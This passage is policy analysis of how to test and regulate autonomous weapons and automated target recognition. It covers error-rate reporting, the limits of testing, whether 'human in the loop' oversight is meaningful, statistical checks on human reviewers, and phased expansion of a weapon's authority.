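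In war, investigators may never learn whether a strike hit the right target. Suppose they review 100 strikes and find that 80 hit the right target, 5 hit the wrong one and 15 cannot be resolved. The error rate is then somewhere between 5% and 20%. An army that leaves out the unresolved cases would report about 6%, so a rule should require it to publish the full range, or at least give it to its inspectors.

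This problem is much worse for people than for equipment. Testers can park tanks and school buses in front of a sensor and know which is which, but they have no comparable way to create thousands of test cases of combatants and non-combatants. The limits of testing therefore support the ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, though the ICRC's own reasons are legal and humanitarian. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before a strike. A sensor could identify the bus correctly both times and still be wrong about whether it is a lawful target.

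If the law requires only a human in the loop, that person's approval may be nominal. DiNapoli objects that the phrase sets no minimum quality for the person's involvement, and that almost any system can qualify, depending on how one defines the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering, but only supervises if the loop covers speed alone. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the human may become a "passive approver" of a system's recommendations.

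A rule could require tests of the human reviewer as well as the machine. If a reviewer rejects 59 well-chosen planted false matches in a row, an inspector can be 95% confident that the reviewer accepts fewer than 5% of matches like those. The rule would also have to give reviewers enough time for each case, because a reviewer who passes with five minutes per face may fail with 20 seconds.

Delay is the most serious of these objections when a missile is approaching, and a sensible law would allow an exception to human confirmation. But the exception removes a safeguard, so the law should require stricter testing in advance. Police who search recorded images seldom need such an exception, since two careful reviews take minutes and the investigation often takes months.

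Testing also takes time. At 20 live trials a day, 30,000 trials would take more than four years, and an army at war is unlikely to wait that long. It could instead expand a weapon's authority as the evidence grows. After 3,000 trials without an error, testers can be confident only that the false positive probability is below 1 in 1,000. To reach the same certainty, the prior odds would then have to be about ten times as high as after 30,000 trials. Commanders could at first let the weapon act alone only where similar-looking civilian objects are very rare.
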